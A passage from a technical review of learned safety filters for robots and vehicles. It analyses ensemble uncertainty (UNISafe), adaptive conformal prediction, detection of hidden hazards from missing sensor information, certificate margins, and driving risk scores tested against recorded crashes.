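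A second experiment with the round obstacle combined 1,000 expert recordings that stayed out of the unsafe set with a varying number of recordings of random driving. Without any random driving, the plain latent safety filter had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 0.84. With 50 random recordings, the plain filter reached 0.84 and UNISafe 0.93. With 500, both reached 0.97. Using uncertainty can thus partly make up for missing data, but it adds little once the data cover the hazard.

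The benefit was also concentrated in difficult situations. With 50 random recordings, UNISafe's fallback policy kept the car safe in 82% of 181 starts that pointed towards the obstacle, compared with 63% for the plain filter. Across all of the roughly 10,000 safe starts, it did slightly worse, at 97% compared with 98%. Driving out of the square was safe but unfamiliar, so the team switched off the penalty there using the car's true position, which a real robot would not have.

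### Blocks and a Jenga tower

The next test was a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starts:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
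| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the plain filter, and the arm still completed slightly more tasks. To achieve this, it replaced more than a third of the actions. The separation mattered more here, because without it the filter had about the same failure rate but left 28% of the runs unfinished.

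The plain filter sometimes increased failures. A different task policy, trained to imitate safe demonstrations, failed in 44% of runs without a filter, 51% with the plain filter and 15% with UNISafe. The team also varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, which is a more direct test of generalisation. The imitation policy then failed in 58% of runs without a filter, 62% with the plain filter and 31% with UNISafe. Another 31% of the UNISafe runs ended unfinished, so the policy completed the task in only 38%.

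For a hardware test, Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 720 recordings of a robot arm playing Jenga, 90 of which showed failures. They then replayed 50 sequences of movements that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 4 replays (8%) with UNISafe and 41 (82%) with the plain filter, even though they had given the plain filter a higher safety threshold to help it. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

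But every replayed sequence was dangerous, so a filter that froze the arm at once would presumably have done at least as well. A person steering the arm with UNISafe on could tilt and extract blocks freely, which suggests that the filter did not simply freeze the arm, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test. The replays tested unfamiliar movements, but the blocks were arranged as in training, apart from small variations.

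### Imagined futures that drift back to familiar ground

UNISafe assumes that disagreement within the ensemble reveals when an imagined future has gone wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the same general type of world model, using four simulated tasks such as running and hopping. They generated imagined futures of 50 steps, executed the same actions in the simulator, and compared the imagined body positions with the simulator's.

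From unfamiliar starting states, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the position error kept growing. The imagined movements had drifted back towards well-known parts of the latent space, where the ensemble's predictions agreed. The imagined rewards were also higher than those in the simulator. When a model worked directly on body positions instead, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement rose, so the problem could be detected.

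Some of the fall in disagreement may be regression to the mean, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their unusually high disagreement. That can't explain the result from the familiar starts, where disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew.

A safety filter is less exposed to this than a policy that maximises reward, because the reachability value depends on the worst margin along the path. If the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the threshold at one step, the low margin still counts after the ensemble agrees again. The reachability value does not protect against a long series of small errors that each stay below the threshold. Seo and colleagues limited imagined runs to 20 steps for the car and 30 for the arm, which leaves less time for errors to build up.

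### Comparing predictions with what happens

An ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction from the first step. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of the toy car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

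This is to be expected, because the position, heading and steering command were all familiar and only their consequences had changed. The networks had all learned the old consequences from the same data, so they agreed. For the toy car from the earlier examples, the extra speed would widen the turning circle from 0.8 m to 1.2 m. A car driving straight at the obstacle would have to start turning 1.20 m from the obstacle's centre, but a filter trained at the old speed would not start the turn until 1.02 m.

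ACoFi, another filter in the comparison, also failed. It adjusts its safety threshold when the critic's value differs from the target computed from the next state. The critic and the target both came from the same wrong world model, so they could match and still be wrong about the car.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's prediction error directly. At each step, the model predicts the next latent $\hat z_t$. When the next image arrives, the encoder computes a latent $z_t$ from it, and the prediction error $e_t$ is the distance between the two. The filter then draws a ball around the model's next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and searches the ball for the latent with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the fallback policy takes over. When recent predictions have been accurate, the ball is small and the filter interferes little.

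The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference. Ordinary conformal calibration fixes a threshold in advance and assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. The adaptive version keeps correcting itself during use:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target share of errors that may exceed the radius, $\lambda$ sets how fast the radius adapts, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The next radius is the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of past errors, up to a fixed maximum.

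In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\lambda$ was 0.05. Each error outside the radius therefore lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which increases the radius, and each error inside raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one error in five falls outside. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, five errors in a row outside the radius bring it to zero and the radius to its maximum. That would take half a second in the simulated arm, which ran at ten steps a second.

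Without the maximum, the share of errors outside the radius after $T$ steps is guaranteed to be within

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

of the target, whatever the data look like. With these settings, the expression is $17/T$, or 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. The maximum radius weakens this. It comes from ordinary calibration recordings, so it brings back the assumption that new runs resemble old ones. For the simulated arm, the combined theorem allows up to 47% of the errors in a 100-step run to fall outside the ball, with 95% confidence. It is also a guarantee about prediction errors rather than accidents, and the critic's values inside the ball may themselves be wrong.

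The results were better than the guarantee might lead one to expect. The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods'. Cao and Bansal then created mismatches by delaying the images or changing the time step. With these mismatches, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and often left the arm stuck. The adaptive filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter or ACoFi, although it left more runs unfinished than under ordinary conditions.

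In a hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The team replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in total. Under ordinary conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the adaptive filter still rescued many, because the movement was unfamiliar. When the images arrived ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as the adaptive one. With 20 failed throws per condition, that is a difference of at most ten rescues, but it fits the explanation that unfamiliarity is a poor signal of delay because an old image looks normal.

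The adaptive filter can respond only to prediction errors that have already happened. Suppose the slippery zone starts 1.1 m from the obstacle's centre. At normal speed the car can still escape from there, so the filter lets it continue. As soon as the car speeds up, it can no longer avoid a collision, and the first prediction error comes too late. The filter starts each run with the maximum radius, which gives some protection early on, but the radius may have shrunk by the time the car reaches the zone. An ensemble can in principle flag an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it, so the two signals complement each other.

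### Shifts that matter for the task

A prediction error may have nothing to do with safety. In one of the tomato runs, the error jumped midway because the tomato bounced unpredictably as the arm grasped the dustpan. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot. A delivery drone can crash if it fails to recognise a nearby tree, while failing to recognise an unusual bird far away has little effect. They also note that errors during a trip are correlated, since a vehicle may spend the whole trip in the same bad weather. A robot that can tolerate occasional errors may fail if several occur in a row.

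Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, built a detector that responds only to changes in performance. They trained a policy with a PAC-Bayes bound on its average cost in new environments from the training distribution. If the robot does significantly worse than the bound allows, the environment must have changed in a way that matters. If the average cost in $n$ new trials exceeds the bound by $\tau$, the probability of a result at least that bad without a harmful shift is at most

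$$e^{-2n\tau^2}$$

assuming that the bound itself holds, which it does with a chosen confidence.

In their main example, an arm learned to grasp mugs, with a bound of 10% on its failure rate. Suppose it then fails in three of four attempts. The excess is 0.65, the formula gives 3.4%, and the detector reports a shift at the 5% level. Two failures in three attempts would give 15%, which is too high to report a shift. When the team replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector reported a shift after four trials in simulation and three on the real arm. It reported no shift when the simulated arm continued to grasp mugs.

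The detector can also confirm that conditions are no worse than in training. A version based on confidence intervals limits the rates of both kinds of error, but it returns "unknown" when performance is close to that in training. Two standard detectors that used the outputs of a drone's network were about as good at finding harmful shifts, but they also raised alarms about changes that did not affect the drone's performance.

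This approach requires the robot to incur the cost, which is acceptable for a dropped bowl but not for a crash. A graded cost helps. For the drone, Farid and colleagues used the closest distance to an obstacle, so a series of near misses could reveal a shift. The detector also evaluates a whole set of trials, so it cannot stop a particular dangerous action. And because it monitors the robot's performance rather than its critic, it could miss a badly wrong critic if the task policy rarely proposed anything dangerous.

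### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

All of these detectors measure a proxy for whether the critic's score is right. A familiar input can still get the wrong score. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their world model can be imprecise or biased even where the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is low, and that the ensemble may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty because it is a separate set of networks. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can fail on rare inputs even if the world has not changed, because a finite data set contains few examples of them.

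An unfamiliar input may be harmless. Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the target block in the Jenga tower, and the uncertainty stayed below the threshold, so the arm could carry on. A detector that compared raw images might well have raised an alarm. Mootz and colleagues point out that a safe and an unsafe state can share the same latent, in which case no detector that works on the latent can tell them apart.

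### An alarm needs a safe response

When UNISafe raises an alarm, it hands control to a fallback policy trained in the same world model. If the robot is already outside the training data, that policy may be no more reliable than the critic. Seo and colleagues therefore propose that the robot stop and ask for human help if even the fallback action leads to a transition above the uncertainty threshold. In demonstrations with the Jenga tower, the arm stopped when the scene differed greatly from the training data.

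Stopping is usually a safe fallback for an arm beside a wooden tower, but the toy car cannot stop at all. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that lands whenever it is uncertain, and so may come down on a busy road. They argue that engineers should design the detector and the fallback together, and check that the fallback doesn't create new hazards. They also suggest that a drone could need the fallback less often if it avoided aggressive manoeuvres in regions where it has little data.

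Teams therefore have to test a detector's accuracy together with the robot's response to an alarm. In a simulator, a team can start runs in conditions the training data covers, introduce a change such as ice or a heavier block, and record the state at each alarm. They can then restore that state and check whether the fallback policy still avoids failure. An alarm that comes too late to avoid failure should count as a miss, even if it correctly detects the change.

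## Testing whether the input contains the information the critic needs

Suppose a robot arm tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle is full of rice in half of the recordings and empty in the rest, but the camera images look the same. A critic that receives only the image has to give both cases the same score. From a few hundred recordings, it will learn that about half of these tilts end in a spill. A million more recordings will make that estimate more precise, but they won't help the critic distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

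Moving the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other by the same amount. If the filter rejects the tilt for a share $p$ of full bottles, it also rejects the tilt for a share $p$ of empty ones. The false-unsafe rate is then $p$ and the false-safe rate is $1-p$, so the two add up to 100%, as they would if the filter decided at random.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this problem state aliasing and lists several causes. The sensors may not record the critical detail, the encoder may discard it, or the model may make poor use of earlier observations. The repair depends on the cause. Mootz and colleagues point out that a second encoder can recover the missing detail only if the observation contains it.

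### What an encoder can discard

A world model can predict its own latents perfectly even if its encoder discards the most dangerous part of the state. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that learn to predict the next latent instead of the next image. Suppose a robot's state has two numbers, one that halves at every step and one that doubles. An encoder that keeps only the number that halves loses the one a controller most needs to correct, but its latents are easy to predict, so the prediction error can be zero. Designers usually add a penalty to stop the encoder from giving every image the same latent, but this encoder satisfies it too, because the number that halves still varies.

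To fix this, they train the model to infer the robot's actions during a sequence from the sequence's first and last latents. For linear systems, they prove that if the model reconstructs the actions perfectly, the encoder must keep every direction in which the actions can move the state within that sequence.

### Combining weak observations

If each observation contains a little information, a filter can combine several. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses such a filter for systems with known dynamics and a finite number of states. The filter keeps a range for the probability of each state and updates it after every observation. In one test problem, a robot in a grid has 50 possible states but only three possible observations.

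They give an example with two states that never change into each other, where an action is safe only in state 1. At first, the probability of state 1 is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A signal then arrives that has a probability of 70% to 90% in state 1 and 20% to 40% in state 2. In the worst case, the probability of state 1 is now

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 54\%$$

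A filter that requires a probability of 60% still rejects the action. If the same signal arrives again, the worst-case probability rises to 67% and the filter accepts the action. Repeating the signal raises the probability only because the signal is more likely in one state than in the other. Any number of identical pictures of a closed bottle would leave the probability unchanged.

### Hot wax and hidden rice

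*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested what happens on a real robot arm when the input lacks safety information. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter that received colour and thermal images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one that received only colour images failed in 85% of its 20 trials.

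The colour-only filter's fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate, even though the filter did not always take over late. If the thermal image's brightness scale is linear, it took over at about 69°C on average, with a wide spread. The policy probably left the pan there because the filter's world model could not predict the benefit of lifting it. When Kim and colleagues compared the models' predictions with held-out recordings, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in about 17% of the safe cases, compared with less than 1% for the model with thermal images. If a world model predicts that a lifted pan will overheat anyway, a policy trained on its predictions gains little by lifting it.

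In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle started in a hot area, and the colour images showed burns only after it had left. With only colour images, the fallback policy learned to stay in the hot area, where the damage never became visible. With thermal images, it learned to drive out before the vehicle overheated.

The other task on the real arm was pouring from the bottle of rice. The team ran it 50 times, each with a full bottle and the filter switched off, and recorded the spill probability that the world model predicted for each action chunk, a sequence of 16 commands lasting about a second. The camera-only model gave a probability below 20% to more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper did so for only one.

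Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the images don't show whether the wax is too hot now. The rice problem is a prediction gap, because a spill is obvious once it happens, but the earlier images don't show whether one is coming.

### Measuring the missing information

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, the team measured how much an observation $X$ reduces the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$. This reduction is called mutual information. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the label from the encoder's output, and calculated

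$$\text{score} = \frac{H(Y) - H_{\text{probe}}}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label without any observation, and $H_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's average penalty, which is larger when the probe gives the true label a lower probability. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than always forecasting the average risk, and a score of 1 means it always predicts the correct label with certainty.

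| | Wax, colour | Wax, thermal | Rice, colour | Rice, touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised score | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 96.9% | 99.4% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.6% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 68.7% |

The probe using colour images of the wax was 87% accurate. In the team's test of imagined futures, only about 10% of the cases were unsafe. If a similar share of the wax images were unsafe, a probe that called every image safe would have been about 90% accurate and scored zero for information. The two accuracy figures would then imply that the colour probe recognised only about a third of the overheated cases.

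Kim and colleagues are right that their score separates the two cameras more sharply than plain accuracy does, but balanced accuracy shows the problem just as well. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, so on a scale where guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1, the colour images get 0.25 and the thermal images 0.97.

A low score also doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the method gives a lower bound and a more powerful probe might find a pattern that a linear one can't. The sample was small too. The team had 40 wax recordings and used a tenth of the data, about four recordings, for the final evaluation.

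The rice results show another limit. The colour images scored 0.96 because the label recorded whether rice had already spilled, so the test missed the prediction gap. A second test compared the predicted outcomes of 16-step imagined futures with the real ones. It barely showed the gap, with an F1 score of 0.988 without touch and 0.991 with it. Most of these cases were probably easy, for example because the rice was already falling. The gap was clear only in the cases where the models with and without touch disagreed. The model with touch was right in about 75% of them. This comparison requires a second model with the better sensor.

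### Repairs that cost caution

A robot may not need the extra sensor after deployment if it had one during training. Kim and colleagues trained another wax model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal image. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and less consistently than the filter with a thermal camera, at about 67°C on average instead of 71°C.

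The information score of this model's encoder was only 0.15, lower than the 0.22 of the colour-only model that failed 85% of the time, so the score did not predict which filter would work. The extra training could not add temperature information to a colour image, but it probably taught the model that lifting a pan cools it. This was enough for a task in which lifting was always the right response, but might not be for one that requires keeping the wax at 70°C.

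For the rice, the team used conformal calibration with a target of missing 12% of spills. This set the camera-only filter to reject any pour with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, and the filter with touch to reject those at 24% or more. In 50 trials with full bottles, both filters allowed spills 14% of the time. With empty bottles, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours, but the camera-only filter allowed 18%. The camera-only filter's rate was close to its 14% for full bottles, as one would expect if it can hardly distinguish full bottles from empty ones.

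### Counting safe cases that share a cell with a hazard

Mootz and colleagues express the same problem as a number of needlessly refused actions. Latents are continuous, so two recorded cases almost never have exactly the same latent. They therefore group similar latents and actions into cells and count how many safe cases share a cell with at least one hazard. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe cases and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

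$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose 100 safe cases and 20 hazards fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe cases | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 19 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in B and C, including their 50 safe cases, to avoid every recorded hazard.

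The example also shows that the measure is fragile. A single hazard in cell B contributes 40 of the 50 percentage points. A filter that was allowed to miss one hazard in 20 could accept cell B and refuse only 10 safe cases. The result also depends on where the cells end. If B were split so that the hazard shared a cell with only five safe cases, the overlap would fall to 15%. Whatever the latent contained, the overlap would be 100% with a single cell and zero with a separate cell for every case. The overlap therefore has little meaning on its own, but it can be used to compare latents divided in the same way.

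### Three filters with the same miss rate

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three filters for the ball in the maze, where a movable block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed. The first filter used a world model trained without safety labels. The second used a world model that also learned to predict the labels. The third kept the world model unchanged and added a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The team calibrated all three to miss about 2% of hazards.

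| | Original world model | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards missed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The calibration makes the miss rates nearly equal. It uses only the scores of hazards, so the same bound on the miss rate holds for a filter that refuses 16% of safe actions and one that refuses 32%.

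To test whether the latents encoded the block's position, the team made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the original world model gave both scenes the same decision in all 600 pairs. The filter with the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of pairs. Both encoders received the same images, so the images must have shown the block's position, and the world model's encoder had discarded it. That world model was trained with the action-reconstruction loss that Toso and colleagues propose, which shows that the loss does not necessarily preserve information about obstacles. This is consistent with their theorem, because the ball's actions can't move the block.

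The separate encoder had by far the lowest overlap whether the team divided the latents into 50, 100 or 200 groups. But the overlap values depend on the number of groups. With 200 groups, the separate encoder's overlap fell to 37% and the original world model's to about 85%. Small differences in overlap are also unreliable. In the table, the world model trained with labels had a slightly lower overlap than the original, but its filter refused slightly more safe actions.

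A critic can refuse many safe actions even when its input contains the information it needs. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when given the ball's full state, including the block's position, which is more than it refused when given the separate encoder's latent. The full state contained everything relevant but was apparently harder for the classifier to use. The comparison comes from a single maze, with only one training run for each world model.

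### The labels set the limits of the tests

All these tests need labels that record the hidden hazard. Kim and colleagues could find the estimation gap because their labels for overheated wax came from a thermal camera. If people had labelled the wax by whether it looked melted, the colour images would probably have scored well, and the test would have missed the same danger that the filter missed. Mootz and colleagues took their labels from a simulator that recorded every contact.

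A team can label laboratory data using better sensors than the final robot will have, then check whether the robot's own input predicts those labels. If a new encoder trained on the same input succeeds where the old one failed, the old encoder was the problem. If the new one also fails, the robot's sensors are the likely cause, although poor training could produce the same result. This check doesn't help with hazards that the laboratory sensors also miss.

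### Carrying a proof over to the real system

Missing information also weakens formal proofs. A barrier certificate on the latent is directly valid only for the latent model. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, show that it carries over to the real system if it keeps a margin of

$$\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}$$

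Here $\gamma$ is the largest error in the model's prediction of how the latent changes, $L$ is the steepest slope of the certificate, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the certificate's value may fall. With $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the margin is 0.2. A latent value also counts as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it, so one unsafe state rules out every safe state that maps to the same value.

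Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give this second condition its own margin, the fibre defect. It is the most that true safety can fall below its value at a reference state, among all reachable states with the same latent. In their example, true safety is $1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$, but the encoder keeps only $x_1$. The certificate is $1 - x_1$, which matches true safety when $x_2 = 0$. When $x_1$ is 0.5, the certificate is also 0.5, but $x_2$ can be as high as 0.8, so true safety may be only 0.1, a defect of 0.4. The first margin does not reflect this gap; it is zero because the latent model is exact. In general, a team has to add both margins to the certificate's threshold and then check the barrier condition again at the new boundary.

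Sometimes no finite margin is enough. The paper's example is a cart that balances a pole on a track, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it changes. Two simulated runs started with the same angle but different cart positions and speeds. The latents and control commands were identical throughout, yet one cart ran off one end of the track after 1.8 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. No monitor that receives only the latents and commands could have told the runs apart. Checking the world model's predictions against new latents would not have helped, because those predictions were correct.

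The team also trained 30 ordinary encoders for the cart and 30 with an extra loss that made the cart's position easy to read from the latent. The model error was, if anything, slightly larger with the extra loss. The median estimated defect was 0.80 for the ordinary encoders and 0.03 for those with the extra loss, on a scale where the safest possible state has a value of 1. After subtracting both margins, the team found a certified region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that it could evaluate. The result for the encoders with the extra loss depends on $\alpha$, which the designer chooses. At the lowest value tested, only 3 of the 30 had a certified region.

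All 59 evaluated encoders kept the cart on the track, so the lack of a usable bound did not mean the cart was in danger. The team estimated the margins from samples of the cart's true state, so even the successful encoders have no proof. Nobody can measure the true state for the arm with the bag of sweets, so a team would have to rely on labelled outcomes instead.

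## Evidence from vehicles and robots in use, and what certifiers ask for

In every test described so far, someone chose the situations or the range from which a computer drew them. Records from daily use contain situations that nobody designed, such as a mattress on a motorway or a cyclist going the wrong way round a roundabout. They also show how often each kind of situation occurs. But a critic's error rates are hard to work out from these records.

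### What a record of normal use leaves out

Crashes are rare. *HERMES* (2026), which presents a method for predicting conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, notes that crash counts often need long observation periods to give stable estimates. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet crashes less than once per million miles takes about three million crash-free miles, and a major software update arguably restarts the count.

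Researchers count near misses as well as crashes, assuming that the two share causes and that near misses happen much more often. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and path. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that there is no agreement on which times to collision are dangerous, except at very low values, and that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. The correlation between near misses and crashes also varies with the context, the threshold and the study design. Near misses can therefore help rank situations by severity, but they are unreliable for estimating absolute risk.

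The definition of a near miss can also determine how well a critic scores. Suppose a near miss is any event with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. A critic that receives distances and speeds could get a perfect score by calculating the time to collision, even if it were poor at predicting crashes.

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate crash risk from near misses. They fit a curve to the most severe near misses and extend it to the point of collision, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains. They have done this for six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, using sensor data from automated vehicles.

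The estimated crash rate can be very sensitive to the fitted curve. Suppose a city records 10,000 near misses a year with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and the amount by which they fall below 1.5 seconds follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.15 seconds. The chance that the time to collision reaches zero in a given near miss is then $e^{-10}$, which gives 0.45 crashes a year. If the mean is 0.20 seconds instead, the chance is $e^{-7.5}$ and the estimate rises to 5.5 crashes a year. The method also treats a crash as an extreme near miss. A driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake at all, so near misses among alert drivers may be a poor guide to such crashes.

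Interventions hide errors in the field just as they do in the laboratory. A company can keep the critic from intervening by running it in the background while a person drives, but the driver still intervenes. If the driver notices the danger and brakes, the company records an alarm followed by no crash. It also records only what happened under that driver, not what would have happened under the robot's fallback policy.

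### Learned risk scores and recorded crashes

The robot studies discussed so far used failures from simulations and staged trials. For cars, researchers can test learned risk scores on crashes in ordinary traffic. In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026) trained a model called the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) on recordings of everyday driving, without crash or risk labels.

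Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, describe how it works. A network predicts which gaps between two vehicles are normal in the present circumstances, assuming that the logarithm of the gap follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a gap $s$, the score is

$$F = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\ln s}{\sigma}\right)$$

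where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score is the share of normal gaps that are larger than the present one. If the median gap is 20 m and $\sigma$ is 0.5, a gap of 10 m scores 92% and a gap of 5 m scores 99.7%.

Jiao and colleagues tested GSSM on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. The basic version, which uses only the vehicles' current motion, had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.9. This area is the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) averaged over all levels of recall (the share of dangerous events detected). The median warning came 2.6 seconds before the potential collision. Adding more context improved the results, and GSSM outperformed existing measures for rear-end, merging and turning conflicts.

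The model had no crash labels, so it can't have succeeded by learning to recognise particular types of crash. Its success is good evidence that it generalises from ordinary driving to crashes, but weaker evidence that it generalises to unfamiliar manoeuvres, since ordinary driving includes plenty of merging and turning.

Whether 2.6 seconds is enough depends on the speed and on whether a person or an automatic brake has to react. To stop in time, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ needs a warning at least $t + v/(2a)$ before impact, where $t$ is the reaction time and $a$ is the braking deceleration. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 100 km/h. An automatic brake that reacts in 0.2 seconds, with the same deceleration, needs only 2.2 seconds at 100 km/h. The 2.6 seconds is also a median, so half of the warnings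 gave less time than that.

Near-crashes are also awkward test cases for a safety critic, because if a driver avoided the crash, the car was not yet in the unsafe set, at least for that driver. The toy car that clears the obstacle by 14 cm has had a near-crash, but a perfect critic would have called its starting state safe. A test that counts near-crashes as dangerous therefore rewards a score for detecting closeness to the unsafe set. That is useful for a warning system, but the resulting recall provides little evidence about the false-safe rate as defined here.

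### Unusual driving and dangerous driving

Li and colleagues object that unusual situations can be safe and common ones dangerous. If most drivers on a busy motorway keep a gap of 10 m at 100 km/h, they have about a third of a second to react if the car in front stops instantly. But because 10 m is the median gap, GSSM's score would be only 50%.

Their own method learns from pairs of moments in which one should be riskier. In a recording that ends in a crash or near-crash, the later moment counts as riskier. A moment from such a recording counts as riskier than one from normal driving. The team also alters single measurements, for example by shortening the gap or raising the closing speed. The probability that the model assigns to the first moment being riskier is

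$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two risk scores. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the stated orderings probable. Since the altered pairs use the same kind of rule as a directional test, such a test would no longer be independent evidence for this model.

They compared their model with GSSM and several formulas on the 100-Car study, which recorded about two million miles of driving. Time advantage is the interval between two vehicles passing the same point, and the emergency index is based on the braking needed to avoid a conflict:

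| | Safe recordings without an alarm | Precision | Mean warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time advantage | 84.0% | 98.1% | 2.94 s |
| Emergency index | 83.9% | 97.3% | 3.45 s |
| GSSM | 82.8% | 97.2% | 3.49 s |
| Model trained on pairs | 97.1% | 99.4% | 4.32 s |

The first column is an average over thresholds that detect 90% to 100% of dangerous events. Precision is the highest value reached while detecting at least 90% of those events, and warning time is the longest average reached with a precision of at least 90%. The new model's main advantage is detecting the last tenth of dangerous events without raising many more false alarms. GSSM did no better than the formulas here.

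The test favours the new model, which trained on other dangerous events from the same study, while GSSM learned only from normal driving. The team also excluded any safe recording in which a car braked harder than 1.5 m/s², because it might contain a hidden hazard. This is a low threshold, since a car braking at that rate from 50 km/h takes 64 m to stop. The exclusion makes the task easier because it removes harmless hard braking, which is probably one of the main causes of false alarms.

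The longer warning time is also hard to interpret. The dangerous recordings start at least 4.5 seconds before impact, so an average warning of 4.32 seconds suggests that many alarms came soon after the recording started. The training pairs teach the model that any moment in a dangerous recording is riskier than any moment in normal driving, so it may have partly learned to recognise dangerous recordings rather than the moment when danger begins. RiskProp's rising risk curves had a similar problem.

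Li and colleagues' second test is more convincing because they trained their models on the 100-Car data and tested them on crashes from SHRP2, a larger study with different equipment, regions and drivers. Their method again had better precision and gave earlier warnings than the existing measures.

These figures don't show how often a driver would hear a false alarm. The study used 180 dangerous recordings from the two million miles, or one per 11,000 miles. If a car has one ordinary encounter per mile and the model raises a false alarm in 1% of them, the driver gets about 110 false alarms for every dangerous event. Even if those miles contained five times as many dangerous events, the driver would still get 22 false alarms for each one. Estimating the actual ratio requires continuous recordings of normal driving, including the hard braking.

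### Hazards that collision records do not label

Suppose a household robot hands someone a bowl of peanuts. Its movements and the forces on its gripper are the same whether or not the person is allergic to them, and both cases would count as successes in a collision record.

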